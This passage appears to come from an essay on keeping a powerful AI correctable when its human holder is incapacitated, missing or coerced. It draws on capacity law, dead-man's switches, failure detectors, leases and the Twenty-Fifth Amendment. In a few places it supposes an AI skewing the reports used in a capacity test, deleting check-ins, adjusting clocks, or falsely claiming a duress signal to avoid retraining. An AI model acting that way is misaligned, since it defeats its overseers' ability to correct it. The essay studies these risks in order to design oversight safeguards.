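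Seven years is too long to leave a missing person's house with nobody who can sign for it. The charity Missing People (2020) describes families who could neither pay the mortgage without the missing person's income nor sell the house. The *Guardianship (Missing Persons) Act 2017*, in force since July 2019, therefore lets the High Court appoint a guardian for the missing person's property and money. An applicant normally has to wait until the person has been missing for 90 days, according to the Office of the Public Guardian's *For those left behind the story of a missing person* (2019). The first appointment lasts up to four years, and the Public Guardian, a public official, supervises it. The guardian has to act in the missing person's best interests, and the Act's code of practice covers how the person's past wishes and chance of returning affect what those interests are.

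The two waiting periods fit the formula in the warehouse example. A guardian's powers are temporary and supervised, so a false finding does limited harm (*F* is small) and 90 days is long enough to wait. A declaration of death ends a marriage for good, and a person who returns may recover only part of her property, so the court needs either seven years or persuasive evidence. LexisNexis' *Missing persons and presumption of death* estimates that only about 5% of missing adults are still missing after a week, so a rule that permanently replaced a holder as soon as she was reported missing would usually replace someone who was about to come back.

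A guardian might be able to vote the holder's shares but, like the founder's executor, would still need the keys and the AI's recognition.

### Three ways to define incapacity

Rules about incapacity often leave it undefined. The US Constitution, for example, provides for a president's "inability" without defining the term. A rule could define incapacity by the person's diagnosis, by how wise their decisions are or by what they are able to do.

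Under a definition by diagnosis, a holder would lose her authority when a doctor found that she had a condition such as dementia or a brain injury. This definition is easy to write down, and a rival would need a dishonest doctor to abuse it. But people with the same diagnosis differ greatly in what they can do, and Coventry City Council's guide *Mental Capacity Act 2005* warns against calling anyone incapable simply because of a condition such as a brain injury. The definition also misses a healthy holder under anaesthetic, who cannot correct anything.

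Judging the holder's capacity by the wisdom of her decisions would defeat the purpose of having a holder, even though foolish orders are what do the harm. She is there to overrule the AI and the staff when they think she is wrong. Suppose she shuts down a profitable AI because she suspects a hidden fault. Everyone who doesn't share her suspicion will think the order foolish, and if that were proof of incapacity, they could remove her just when her authority mattered.

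A definition by function avoids both problems. Under England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person is able to make a decision only if she can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, and communicate the decision. She may communicate by talking, sign language or any other means. She counts as able to understand if she could follow an explanation suited to her circumstances, perhaps in simpler words. Trix's *Introduction purpose and principles of the act* explains that she needs to remember the information only long enough to decide.

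The Act also provides that an unwise decision does not by itself show that a person lacks capacity, though it can be a reason to look more closely. If a careful owner suddenly tells her AI to give away all the stock, her colleagues may reasonably ask whether she understood the order. If she can explain what the order will do and why she wants it, she has capacity, even if they dislike her answer.

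Capacity under the Act relates to a specific decision, as Cardiff University's *Mental capacity* notes, so the same person may be able to make one decision but not another. *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide from the mental health charity Mind, gives moving into a care home as an example of a decision that may be too complicated for someone who can make simpler ones. Friends and family can assess capacity for everyday decisions, but harder ones may need a doctor's assessment.

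Assessors start by assuming that the person has capacity. Under the Act, as reproduced by the Legal Action Group, anyone who disagrees must show on the balance of probabilities that she lacks it, meaning that this is more likely than not. In the formula, a threshold of 50% is right only if wrongly finding incapacity does as much harm as missing it. That threshold may be reasonable for a decision about someone's weekly shopping, but it is too low for replacing the holder of a powerful AI with somebody who can retrain it, since the threshold for that was 90% in the warehouse example.

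### The functional test for a holder

Suppose the warehouse AI starts ordering twice as much stock as usual. To correct it, the owner has to authenticate herself, perhaps with a key and a passphrase. She also has to understand a report on what the AI is doing, choose a response, and convey her choice to the AI or to someone who can carry it out.

An assessor can test this with a one-page report from an engineer. A capable owner might say in her own words that either demand is rising or the forecasts are wrong, that a pause could leave the shelves empty, and that carrying on could fill the warehouses with unwanted goods. The assessor should not judge her on whether she then pauses the AI. She also does not need to know how the model's weights produce its orders. Hardly any holder could pass a test that required such knowledge, and the Act requires only an understanding of information relevant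 to the decision.

The Act has no equivalent of authentication. A woman of sound mind fails it if she loses her key, and she then needs another key. If she cannot follow the report, somebody should first try a simpler one. If she cannot speak, she needs another way to answer. She needs a stand-in to make the choice for her only if she cannot understand or weigh it, even with help. If the assessor records which part she failed, instead of just "incapable", someone is much less likely to take over because she lost her key.

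Whoever writes the report used in the test can also influence the result. If the AI writes it, a needlessly technical report could make a capable owner look confused, and a reassuring one could let a confused owner pass by agreeing with it. An engineer the owner trusts should write the report, or at least check it against the records.

The test should be harder for some powers than for others. To order a pause, the owner mainly needs to understand that the AI will stop and the shelves may run low. To approve retraining, she has to compare what the AI does now with what it might do afterwards, including whether it will still accept her corrections. She might therefore keep the power to pause the AI after losing the ability to decide how to retrain it.

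### A stroke, dementia, an operation and a kidnapping

A stroke can take away a holder's speech but leave her judgement intact. She then has capacity under the Act if she can communicate at all, even by blinking for yes or no. But an AI that recognises her only by her voice would wrongly treat her as absent. She could prevent this by setting up a second way to authenticate herself before she falls ill. Somebody still has to test her understanding, because a stroke that damages speech may damage comprehension too.

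Whoever asks her the questions also gains influence. She can blink to reject a proposal to retrain the AI, but she cannot suggest a shutdown that nobody has mentioned. Two helpers could work from a fixed list of questions that includes whether to pause the AI and whether to shut it down.

Slow dementia has no clear starting date. The holder may go on entering a familiar passphrase correctly long after she has stopped following the reports, so every sign the AI receives suggests that she is in charge. A missed finding of incapacity can therefore last for years. Removing her at diagnosis would often be too early, but waiting until she gives a disastrous order would be too late. Regular functional tests are better, but anyone who controls the timetable can abuse them. Suppose a healthy holder has a 5% chance of failing any one test because she is tired or distracted. If she is tested every month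 and a single failure removes her, she has a 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, chance of losing her authority within a year. Requiring two failures in a row lowers this to under 3%, provided that her bad days are independent, but it delays a correct finding by at least a month.

Her ability may also vary from day to day. If she understands a retraining order on Monday but has forgotten it by Thursday, Monday's decision may still have been sound, because the law requires her to retain the information only while she decides. If an order cannot be reversed, it would be sensible to ask her again on another good day and act only if she gives the same answer.

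Under a general anaesthetic, the same woman cannot do any of the four things for six hours. Nobody needs to prove her incapacity, because the surgeon can give the date in advance and she will probably be well again by evening. She can pause the AI beforehand or name a stand-in for the day. The risk of a mistake is greatest just after she wakes, when she may remember her passphrase before she can judge a report, so her first message should not be enough to end the pause or the stand-in's role.

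The kidnapping of a healthy holder is the hardest case. The Act would not treat her as lacking capacity, because it applies only when an inability to make a decision comes from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. But if her kidnappers prevent her from communicating, she cannot convey a decision, so she is incapable for the purpose of correcting an AI. Other people may not regard her as missing if they know where she is. The Uniform Probate Code has a useful separate category, since it accepts an official record that a person is "detained" as prima facie evidence of that fact.

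The problem is worse if the kidnappers let her speak. She can then authenticate herself, follow the report and send a clear order, so she passes all four parts of the test even though the kidnappers chose the order. Because a functional test measures only her ability, a plan must also require that she is free to refuse, which the AI usually cannot check from the order itself. Coerced messages are also a basic weakness of any arrangement that relies on regular check-ins.

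### How long an AI can go without correction

Whether six hours under anaesthetic matters depends on what the AI can do in six hours. Let *v* be the number of decisions it makes in an hour, *e* the share of them that are mistakes the holder would have corrected, and *u* the share of those mistakes that nobody can undo later. If people are willing to accept *L* permanent mistakes, the longest tolerable absence in hours is

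*T* = *L* / (*v* × *e* × *u*).

Suppose one decision in a thousand is a mistake, one mistake in ten is permanent, and people will accept one permanent mistake. An AI that places ten stock orders a day could then go without its holder for 1,000 days, while one that makes 10,000 decisions an hour could do so for only one hour. The faster AI would make six permanent mistakes during the six-hour operation, and 2,160 in the 90 days before a family can normally apply for guardianship. English law's waiting periods are tolerable for houses and bank accounts because little happens to them in three months.

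The formula is probably too optimistic because it assumes that mistakes happen at a steady rate, whereas a fault that nobody corrects may repeat or get worse. Some mistakes are also too serious to accept even once, such as destroying the only backup of the system. The AI should not be able to do anything like that without the holder's approval, however short her absence.

People can lengthen the tolerable absence by making the AI slower or its actions easier to undo. If only one in a thousand of its mistakes were permanent, the fast AI could run for 100 hours instead of one. That would easily cover an absence for surgery, but not dementia or a long captivity. It would also leave time to call the owner's sister before anyone decided that the owner was missing.

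## Dead-man's switches: inferring absence from silence

If the warehouse owner lives alone and has a stroke on a Friday evening, her staff may not notice until Monday. A dead-man's switch is meant to shorten that delay. It acts when an expected signal from a person stops, so it doesn't depend on a witness.

To set up a dead-man's switch, the person who can correct the AI has to choose a signal, an interval, a timeout, a warning and an action. Her signal might be a passphrase she enters on her phone every morning at nine, which makes the interval one day. The timeout is the length of silence that sets off the switch, say three missed signals. Before then, a computer that the AI doesn't control telephones her as a warning. If she still hasn't responded by the timeout, the computer pauses the AI.

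### Trains, email accounts and missiles

Railways use dead-man's switches to stop a train whose driver has collapsed or fallen asleep. The American version is the alerter, which the Code of Federal Regulations (*49 CFR 229*) defines as a device that monitors whether the driver is using the controls. If the driver changes nothing for a set time, lights and sounds prompt them with increasing urgency. If they still neither move a control nor press a reset button, the brakes stop the train.

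The federal rule, which FindLaw reproduces, sets the interval in seconds at 2,400 divided by the speed in miles per hour, give or take ten seconds. A driver has 40 seconds at 60 miles an hour and 80 seconds at 30. Either way, the train covers two-thirds of a mile before the alarm sounds, so the rule in effect limits distance rather than time. A switch for an AI could count the AI's decisions instead of hours, so that it would act sooner when the AI was busy. The rule also requires crews to test the alerter before leaving an initial terminal, by letting it run out and apply the brakes. The warehouse owner could run the same kind of test once a year to find out whether her AI pauses.

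A dead-man's switch needs a signal that an incapacitated person can't send. In January 2003, a driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack at the controls. His train had a pedal that should have applied the brakes when he stopped pressing it correctly, but the weight of his legs appears to have held it in place. The train entered a curve at 117 km/h, almost twice the limit, and crashed, killing him and six other people. Investigators also found marks suggesting that some drivers wedged the pedal with a signalling flag to rest their legs. The train had a newer device that required the driver to use the controls or press a button, but the railway had not yet switched it on.

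Pressing a button doesn't prove much either. On another type of locomotive, crews passed signals at danger and kept acknowledging the alarm until a collision was inevitable, because they had learned to press the button without thinking. A familiar passphrase has the same weakness, since a holder with dementia might still enter it. The owner's check-in could sometimes include a question about the AI's report for that day, chosen so that she could answer it only if she had understood the report.

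More frequent or more difficult check-ins, however, take attention away from other tasks. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Concern regarding a vigilance timing cycle* describes a complaint that on long journeys the prompts could come every 25 seconds, and that train drivers had to look away from the track to check the light and might miss a signal. This is one person's concern, not the result of an investigation, but an owner who spends much of her time on check-ins will also have less time to read about what her AI is doing.

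Google's Inactive Account Manager lets the user choose an inactivity period of 3 to 18 months, according to the Digital Death Directory. Google counts sign-ins, recent activity, use of Gmail and automatic contact from Android phones as signs that the user is still there, so the user doesn't have to remember to check in. But a phone that stayed plugged in after its owner's death might keep sending one of these signals.

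When the period ends, Google emails the people the user has named and, if the user chose this option, lets them download selected data. Before downloading anything, they must enter a code sent to a phone number the user supplied, in case someone else has gained access to the email. In one test, Google sent the user four rounds of warnings during the final month, then waited two days after the deadline before emailing the contact.

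The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, in service since 1985, is a dead-man's switch that can send a launch order to nuclear missiles after an attack has destroyed the country's commanders. In most public accounts, it can do so only if officials have activated it during a crisis, sensors for light, radioactivity, pressure and ground movement indicate a nuclear strike, and contact with the military command is lost. Accounts differ on whether a crew in a bunker makes the final decision. Silence alone would be a terrible reason to launch, since a broken cable could cause it. Relying on a single sensor would be little better. In 1983 a Soviet warning satellite mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles.

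The owner could also combine conditions, so that her switch acts only if she has missed three check-ins and her sister has not heard from her either. If the sister would be out of touch with a healthy owner one time in twenty, and the two causes of silence are independent, the second condition removes 95% of the false alarms. The causes are not independent if, for example, the sisters have gone sailing together. Each extra condition also gives someone another way to keep the switch from acting when it should, such as texting the sister from the dead woman's phone.

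### Stopping a system or transferring power over it

An alerter stops a train, and Cora's shutdown after Prince has been missing for a long time is the same type of switch. Inactive Account Manager releases information. Other switches could transfer a power, such as the authority to retrain an AI.

A false alarm usually does much less harm if the switch only stops something. When an alert driver forgets to press the button, the train arrives late. When the owner's phone breaks and the switch pauses her AI, she can buy another phone and restart the AI. Stopping can still be dangerous if people depend on the AI, so she has to make the pause safe beforehand.

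Released information cannot be recalled. In the test of Google's service, the contact lost access about a day after the user signed in again, but would have kept anything already downloaded. The user got no warning that a download had taken place. Deletion is also permanent. Google may also delete the contents of an account that nobody has used for two years, after sending notices to the account and any recovery address.

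Transferring the power to correct an AI by mistake may be worse than releasing data by mistake, because the new holder can use the power to keep it. If a false alarm transferred the owner's authority to her deputy while she was at sea, the deputy could retrain the AI to reject her, and she would no longer have the authority to reverse this.

Pausing the AI and transferring the owner's authority to someone who could retrain it need different timeouts. By the earlier estimates, a 10% chance that the owner cannot act is enough to justify the pause, but the transfer requires a chance of more than 90%.

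### Crashed computers and slow ones

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in machines. A program on one computer often needs to know whether a program on another has crashed, but it can observe only which messages arrive. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson considered a group of programs that must all agree on either 0 or 1. Every message eventually arrives, but it may take any length of time, and the programs have no synchronised clocks. No program can then tell whether another has crashed or is only running very slowly. They proved that, under these conditions, no method can guarantee agreement if even one program might crash.

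The proof starts from a state in which both answers are still possible. Fischer and colleagues show that, for any waiting message, events can occur in an order that delivers it and still leaves both answers possible. Repeating this step keeps the group undecided forever. In the sequence they construct, every message arrives and no process dies. The possibility of a death is enough to prevent a decision, because a method that has to tolerate one death cannot depend on hearing from every process.

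The owner's deputy, her lawyer and the AI also have to agree on who is in charge. If the lawyer still takes orders from the owner and the AI has switched to the deputy, they may act on contradictory instructions. Fischer and colleagues say that, despite the theorem, such problems may be solvable in practice under realistic assumptions about timing. For a person, the assumption might be that a healthy owner always answers within three days. That assumption about her habits is usually true, but silence cannot confirm it.

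Another approach is to accept that a detector will make mistakes and ask how good it needs to be. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) judges detectors by completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every process that has crashed, and accuracy limits how often it suspects processes that are still running. A detector can easily achieve completeness alone by suspecting every process, or accuracy alone by suspecting none. In the terms used for holders, poor completeness produces missed findings and poor accuracy produces false ones.

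Chandra and Toueg describe a detector in which each process regularly sends the others a message that it is alive. If a message doesn't come in time, the others suspect the sender. If it comes late, they withdraw the suspicion and allow that sender more time in future. As long as message delays have an upper limit, even an unknown one, the time allowed eventually exceeds that limit and the false suspicions stop.

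Lengthening the timeout after each false alarm would be risky when monitoring a person. An owner who often goes sailing would end up with a very long timeout, and if she then had a stroke, the system would take just as long to detect it. A rival who wanted to hide her death could first cause a few harmless false alarms to lengthen the timeout. Chandra and Toueg assume that processes fail only by stopping, never recover and never send false messages, but an owner can recover and the people around her may lie.

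In Chandra and Toueg's methods, a suspicion that a process has crashed is only a hint. A wrongly suspected process stays in the group, and the mistake may delay an agreement but can't make two processes decide differently. They contrast this with Isis, a system that removed any process it suspected, so a healthy process that had been forced out looked the same as one that had crashed. Because each mistake removed a healthy process, Isis needed a timeout close to the longest plausible delay, more than ten seconds in the version of the time. If a mistake only delays agreement, the timeout can be closer to the average delay.

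A plan that locks the owner out as soon as her switch goes off would work like Isis. If the switch wrongly found her absent, the lockout would make that finding true, because she could no longer correct the AI. If the switch only pauses the AI and her key still works, her next message corrects the mistake.

### Permissions that expire

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, found a way for a server to proceed without knowing whether a silent computer has crashed or merely lost its connection. Workstations keep copies of files from a central server, and a copy goes out of date if somebody changes the original. A lease requires the server to get a workstation's approval before changing a file, but only for a limited time, such as ten seconds. If the workstation is unreachable, the server waits for the lease to expire and then makes the change.

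Short leases reduce the wait after a failure, but workstations must renew them more often. Gray and Cheriton estimated from measurements of one system that ten seconds was a good compromise. A ten-second lease would cut the messages needed to keep copies up to date to a tenth of the number required without leases, and the server would do only 4.5% more work in total than if leases never expired.

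The warehouse owner could give her AI permission to run for seven days and renew it each morning. If she stopped, the permission would expire without anyone having to decide what had happened to her. She could make her own key expire in the same way, so that a thief who found it years later could not use it. But then two weeks at sea would disable the key even though she was well. The AI should just pause when a key expires, because the expiry doesn't show who should have the next one.

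Leases depend on accurate clocks. A workstation whose clock runs slow may keep using a lease that the server treats as expired. In Gray and Cheriton's design, the workstation therefore treats its lease as shorter than the server does, to allow for delivery time and uncertainty about the clocks. Similarly, the AI could stop after six days while the deputy waited the full seven before doing anything that relied on the AI having stopped. The AI must not be able to adjust the clock.

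### The arithmetic of missed check-ins

Suppose the owner forgets or fails to send a daily check-in with probability *q*, independently of what happened on other days. The switch acts after *k* misses in a row. A false alarm then requires one successful check-in followed by *k* misses, which has probability *q*ᵏ × (1 − *q*) for any given starting day. Over a year, the expected number of false alarms is about

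365 × *q*ᵏ × (1 − *q*).

If *q* is 2%, she misses about seven mornings a year, and a switch that acts after one miss gives as many false alarms. At *k* = 2 there is about one false alarm every seven years, and at *k* = 3 about one every 350 years. Waiting a third day seems to eliminate false alarms almost completely.

The last figure is far too optimistic, because missed mornings often have a common cause. The owner may spend a week in hospital without her phone, be detained by police abroad or lose the device that holds her key. If she has a 1% chance each year of such an absence and soon returns from it, that adds 0.01 false alarms a year, more than three times the figure for three unrelated misses. Waiting a fourth day would make the unrelated misses negligible but leave nearly all of the 0.01. A company running this switch for 100 holders should expect about one false alarm a year, whereas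 the formula alone gives one every three or four years.

The owner's staff can use the same numbers to work out what they should believe after a silence. Suppose that on any day she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying or becoming incapable for a long time. The table compares this with the chance that a harmless silence begins on the same day, first counting only unrelated misses and then adding the week-long absences.

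| Check-ins missed in a row | Chance she is really gone, unrelated misses only | Chance she is really gone, week-long absences included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 19% |
| 3 | 93% | 74% |
| 4 | almost 100% | 78% |

Pausing the AI after two misses is reasonable, since 19% is above the 10% threshold. After three misses, the simple calculation would justify transferring her authority, because 93% is above 90%, but the calculation that includes hospital stays and lost devices would not. Waiting one more day barely helps, and it would be more useful to wait until most such absences have ended. If nine in ten are over within a fortnight, two weeks of silence raises the probability to about 97%. These numbers depend on guesses about one imaginary owner, and a real plan would need the actual owner's record of missed check-ins. A telephone call to the hospital could also settle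 the matter much sooner.

For a fast AI, even two days may be too long. The AI in the earlier example, which makes 10,000 decisions an hour, could go only one hour without correction before it made a permanent mistake. To detect an absence within an hour from three missed check-ins, its owner would have to check in every 20 minutes, day and night. She has to sleep, so whatever the timeout, the AI must either stop when she goes to bed or be restricted to actions that people can undo.

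### Blocked check-ins

The formula describes check-ins missed by accident. A rival could trigger the switch deliberately by preventing enough check-ins, for example by stealing the owner's phone, jamming its signal or inviting her somewhere with no reception. An administrator of the computer that receives the check-ins could delete them. An AI with access to that computer could do the same, which is one reason to keep the computer separate from the AI.

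The owner may not realise that anything is wrong, because her phone could show the message as sent each morning even though nothing had arrived. The receiving computer should return a signed receipt, and she should telephone her lawyer if it doesn't come. Warnings also need to travel by a different route, because stealing the phone would defeat the check-in, the reminder and the final alert if all three went through it.

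A longer timeout makes it harder to block the owner's messages until the switch triggers, because it's easier to keep someone out of contact for three days than for three weeks without anybody noticing. But it also means a real absence goes undetected for longer. It is safer to reduce what a rival can gain from triggering the switch. A deputy has a strong motive to block the owner's messages if the switch makes him the AI's new principal, but gains little if it pauses the AI instead. Even then, a competitor might benefit from the outage, and an extortionist might threaten to cause one.

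### Forged check-ins

Someone can also continue a dead or captive holder's check-ins so that the switch never triggers. The easiest way is to type the holder's passphrase. An assistant who knows it can do this every morning for years, perhaps to keep his job or because he prefers an AI that nobody corrects.

Voice and video check-ins have become much easier to fake. In February 2025, callers imitating the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million, supposedly to help free kidnapped journalists. The following month, according to Singapore's police, a company's finance director transferred more than US$499,000 after a video call with fraudsters posing as its executives. In July 2025 the US State Department warned its diplomats that an impostor had used AI to imitate the secretary of state, Marco Rubio. The impostor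 had contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress.

These impostors did not have to keep up the pretence every day for months in front of people who knew the victim well. But a daily check-in is short and predictable, and the forger may have recordings of hundreds of earlier ones. The cases are good evidence that a familiar face or voice no longer proves who is speaking, though they are weaker evidence of how long a forger could deceive a sister who asked unexpected questions.

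A cryptographic key stored in a small device protects against imitation, because copying the owner's voice does not reveal the key. But anyone who steals the device and its code can use it. The owner could add a live question whose answer isn't in her email, or see her lawyer in person once a month. If she died, her lawyer would notice her absence within a month, even if her assistant kept sending perfect check-ins.

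A healthy owner misses more check-ins when they are difficult. If a stricter procedure raised *q* from 2% to 10%, a switch that acted after three misses would give 0.33 false alarms a year instead of 0.003, more than a hundred times as many. So it would be sensible to keep the daily check-in easy and make the occasional one demanding.

### Coerced check-ins and duress signals

If kidnappers force the owner to check in, the switch will not trigger for as long as they can make her cooperate, because the messages do come from her.

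A duress signal lets the owner secretly indicate that she is acting under threat. Some burglar alarms accept a second code that turns off the siren as usual but also alerts a security company. The owner could have a second check-in passphrase that appears to her kidnappers to work normally but silently notifies her lawyer.

If the AI pauses or refuses an order after a duress signal, the kidnappers may guess the reason and hurt the owner, but if it obeys, they get what they wanted. One solution is to delay every retraining order by the same amount, perhaps 48 hours, with or without a duress signal. The kidnappers then learn nothing from the delay, and the owner can truthfully tell them that she can't shorten it. Her lawyer has two days to call the police and stop the order from taking effect.

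The signal should go to people and not only to the AI. Otherwise, an AI that wanted to avoid retraining could claim that the owner had sent the signal and that her order was therefore invalid. The signal alone should not appoint a stand-in, because a deputy who had learned the second passphrase could send the signal while the owner was asleep and take over her authority.

Duress signals also fail in more ordinary ways. The owner may forget a phrase she has never used, or mistype her normal one and send the police to her door by accident. Kidnappers who know the plan includes a duress phrase may threaten harm if anyone comes, and she may decide it is safer not to use it. A check-in without a duress signal is therefore weak evidence that she is free.

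### What a lost signal can establish

Suppose the owner last checked in on Monday and the switch acts after Thursday's miss. The receiving computer's record shows that no valid check-in has reached it for three days. To check whether the computer or its connection is at fault, her lawyer's office could send a test message every hour by the same route. If the test messages also stopped on Tuesday, an engineer should check the computer and connection before anyone assumes that something has happened to the owner.

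If the tests arrived but her check-ins did not, her staff have lost contact with her, but they can't tell why from the record. Her silence would be the same if she were dead, under anaesthetic, sailing, locked in a cellar or looking for her phone. Her staff would issue a new key if she had lost her phone, call the police if she had been kidnapped, and appoint a stand-in if she had had a stroke. They would need a permanent successor only if she had died. A longer timeout makes some of these explanations less likely, but it can't establish which one is right, and a rival who is blocking her messages can keep blocking them until it expires.

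Losing contact with the person who can correct an AI is a good enough reason to pause it, because an AI that nobody can correct is a problem whatever the cause. It is also a good reason to phone the hospitals and send someone to the person's house, since a neighbour with a spare key might learn more in ten minutes than anyone could by watching the switch for another month.

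## Constitutional clauses for a leader who cannot serve

For 178 years, the US Constitution let the vice president take over from a president who was unable to serve, but did not specify who would decide whether the president was unable. John Dickinson, a delegate to the convention that drafted it in 1787, asked what "disability" covered and "who is to be the judge of it". The Twenty-Fifth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1967, settled the second question (Neale, 2018, *Presidential Disability Under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment*). France and the United Kingdom also have clauses for a leader who cannot serve, but they divide the responsibilities differently.

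### Garfield, Wilson and Eisenhower

President James Garfield was shot in July 1881 and died 79 days later. He was lucid for much of that time but signed only one official paper. His Cabinet unanimously wanted Vice President Chester Arthur to take over the president's duties, but its members disagreed about whether Garfield could take them back if he recovered. They decided that they could not act without consulting Garfield, who was too weak to discuss it. Arthur went home to New York so that he would not look like a usurper. Although everyone knew that Garfield was incapacitated, the country had no acting president, partly because it had no rule for his return.

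President Woodrow Wilson's incapacity lasted longer, and the people around him concealed it. On 2 October 1919 a stroke paralysed his left side and affected his vision, speech and emotions. His wife Edith, his doctor Cary Grayson and his secretary Joseph Tumulty decided who could see him, and they reportedly made many policy decisions on his behalf. Over the next four months Secretary of State Robert Lansing convened the Cabinet 21 times, evidently without Wilson's knowledge. When the Cabinet discussed whether the vice president might take over, Grayson and Tumulty intervened in person to end the discussion. Wilson eventually learned of the meetings, accused Lansing of trying to usurp his authority and obtained his resignation. Wilson stayed in office until his term ended in March 1921, seventeen months after the stroke.

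During Wilson's illness, a national government failed to find that its president could not serve. The three people who knew most about his condition also had the most influence to lose if others learned of it. One of them was his doctor, so a rule that relied on the president's own physician would probably have failed. A default rule also helped to hide the problem. While Congress is sitting, a bill that the president neither signs nor sends back within ten days becomes law anyway, and 28 bills did so during the worst of Wilson's illness. An AI that treated its holder's silence as consent would likewise carry on without her, and its staff would have less reason to ask where she was.

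Other presidents hid their illnesses or left their deputies unprepared. Surgeons removed a tumour from Grover Cleveland's mouth aboard a private yacht in 1893, while reporters believed he was on a fishing trip. Nobody told his vice president, and the public found out in 1917. Franklin Roosevelt met Harry Truman only eight times between September 1944 and his death in April 1945, and Truman learned about the atomic bomb after becoming president. A stand-in as badly informed as Truman could lawfully take over the job of correcting an AI without knowing what needed correcting.

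After a heart attack, an operation and a mild stroke, President Dwight Eisenhower published an agreement with Vice President Richard Nixon in March 1958. If Eisenhower became unable to serve, he would tell Nixon if possible. If he could not communicate, Nixon would decide whether to take over, after consulting whomever he thought appropriate. In either case, Eisenhower alone would decide when he had recovered. John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson made similar agreements with their deputies.

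These agreements depended on trust between two people. Nixon could have declared Eisenhower incapable without anyone else's consent, and Eisenhower could have cancelled the declaration as soon as he could speak. Like Harms's rule for Cora, the agreement did not provide for a president who could still talk but had lost his judgement. After Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, people asked who could have declared him incapable if he had survived in a coma. Congress proposed the Twenty-Fifth Amendment less than two years later.

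### Stepping aside voluntarily under Section 3

Section 3 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US Constitution is for presidents who know they will be unable to serve. The president sends a written declaration to the Speaker of the House of Representatives and the Senate's president pro tempore, a senior senator who presides when the vice president is absent. The vice president then becomes acting president. The president can end the arrangement with a second letter, without anyone else's agreement.

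The drafters deliberately made it easy for a president to resume power, because one who feared losing it for good would avoid handing it over at all. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 5* (2024), Representative Emanuel Celler, who managed the amendment in the House, argued that an assured return would also help the vice president, since nobody could accuse an acting president of usurpation. Vice President Chester Arthur had feared that accusation in 1881.

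Presidents have used Section 3 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment only for medical procedures under sedation or anaesthetic. Ronald Reagan handed over his powers for about eight hours in July 1985 while surgeons removed a growth from his intestine. He wrote that he was not invoking the amendment, because he did not want to bind later presidents for such short absences. Most scholars think he used it anyway. George W. Bush invoked it openly in 2002 and 2007, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment* (2024) also lists Joe Biden's use of it in 2021.

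Reagan's aides visited him in hospital on the day of his operation and asked whether he felt well enough to resume his powers. He said he did and signed the letter. In 2002, Bush woke at 7:31 a.m. but did not take his powers back until 9:24, after his doctor had examined him. The doctor had recommended the extra time to make sure the sedative had no after-effects. The amendment requires neither the delay nor the examination. A holder could require both in her own letter by naming a minimum delay and the doctor who must see her first.

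### Section 4 step by step

Section 4 applies when a president cannot or will not step aside. The vice president and a majority (at least eight) of the heads of the 15 executive departments send a written declaration to the same two officers of Congress. The vice president immediately takes over the president's powers as acting president, while the president keeps the title.

The president can answer at any time with a written declaration "that no inability exists", and then resumes power unless the vice president and a majority of the department heads contradict it within four days. If they do, Congress decides. It must assemble within 48 hours if it is not already sitting, and then has 21 days to vote. The vice president stays in charge only if two-thirds of each House votes that the president is unable to serve. Any other result, including a failure to vote, restores the president. The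 procedure can take up to 27 days (4 + 2 + 21) from the president's declaration.

If every member votes, two-thirds means 67 of the 100 senators and 290 of the 435 representatives. Either 34 senators (about 6% of Congress) or 146 representatives can therefore restore a president, however the other chamber votes. The two-thirds is calculated from members who are present and voting, so absences lower these numbers.

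Section 4 protects a president more than impeachment, the procedure for removing a president for misconduct. Both require two-thirds of the Senate, but impeachment needs only a simple majority of the House. In the warehouse formula's terms, the drafters treated a false finding that displaces an elected president for long as much more harmful than a missed one. They were less strict about the first few days, when nine officials can transfer power at once. Only a lasting transfer needs hundreds of votes. For the same reason, the warehouse example sets a lower threshold for a pause than for a transfer of authority. Unlike a deputy who can only pause an AI, however, the acting president gets all the powers of the office on the first day.

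Congress's decision may not end the dispute. John Feerick, a legal scholar who has written histories of the 25th Amendment, points out that a president who loses the vote can issue another declaration of recovery and start the procedure again. Executive Functions' *The Problem with the 25th Amendment* warns that the struggle could continue indefinitely. A similar rule for an AI should let someone who has recovered try again to regain the authority to correct it, but perhaps not immediately.

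### Who holds power during the four days

The amendment does not state outright who is in charge between the president's declaration of recovery and the vice president's reply. Under its wording, the president "shall resume" power unless the others object within four days. This could mean that the president resumes power immediately and loses it again if they object, or that the president resumes power only after four days without an objection.

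Commentators differ on whether a president who contests a declaration of incapacity resumes office immediately. Sunstein, in *The 25th Amendment's Gatekeeper*, writes that a president who protests gets the job back, and gets it back again if the issue reaches Congress and two-thirds of both Houses do not vote against him. Neale also writes in his summary that the president resumes office on sending the message, but he concludes in his detailed analysis that the language "arguably" requires a wait of at least four days. *Could the 25th Amendment be invoked against Trump?* (Jacobson and Sherman, 2026) and *How the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Applies Today* (Just Security, 2026), an analysis by a Yale Law School clinic, both describe the vice president as remaining in charge if the officials renew their declaration.

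The second reading makes more sense of the procedure. A president who returned at once could use the four days to dismiss the department heads who had voted against him, and perhaps deprive the vice president of a majority. Power could also change hands three times within a week. But this argument is not a reliable way to settle who is in command when the president and vice president are both giving orders to the armed forces.

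A smaller disagreement is about when the first transfer happens. Neale thinks the wording suggests that the two officers of Congress must receive the declaration before it takes effect, while Just Security holds that sending it is enough. The difference is probably a matter of minutes, but the AI makes 10,000 decisions an hour, so a rule for it should name one event as the moment of transfer, such as an independent computer recording the last required signature.

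### Why the drafters left "inability" undefined

The Twenty-fifth Amendment deliberately leaves "inability" undefined because its drafters could not foresee every way in which a president might become unable to serve. Senator Birch Bayh, its principal author, spoke of an impairment of the president's faculties that left him unable to make or communicate decisions about his own competence to serve. Representative Richard Poff gave the examples of a president who is unconscious or paralysed and cannot hand over power, and one whose mental illness leaves him unable or unwilling to make any rational decision, including the decision to step aside.

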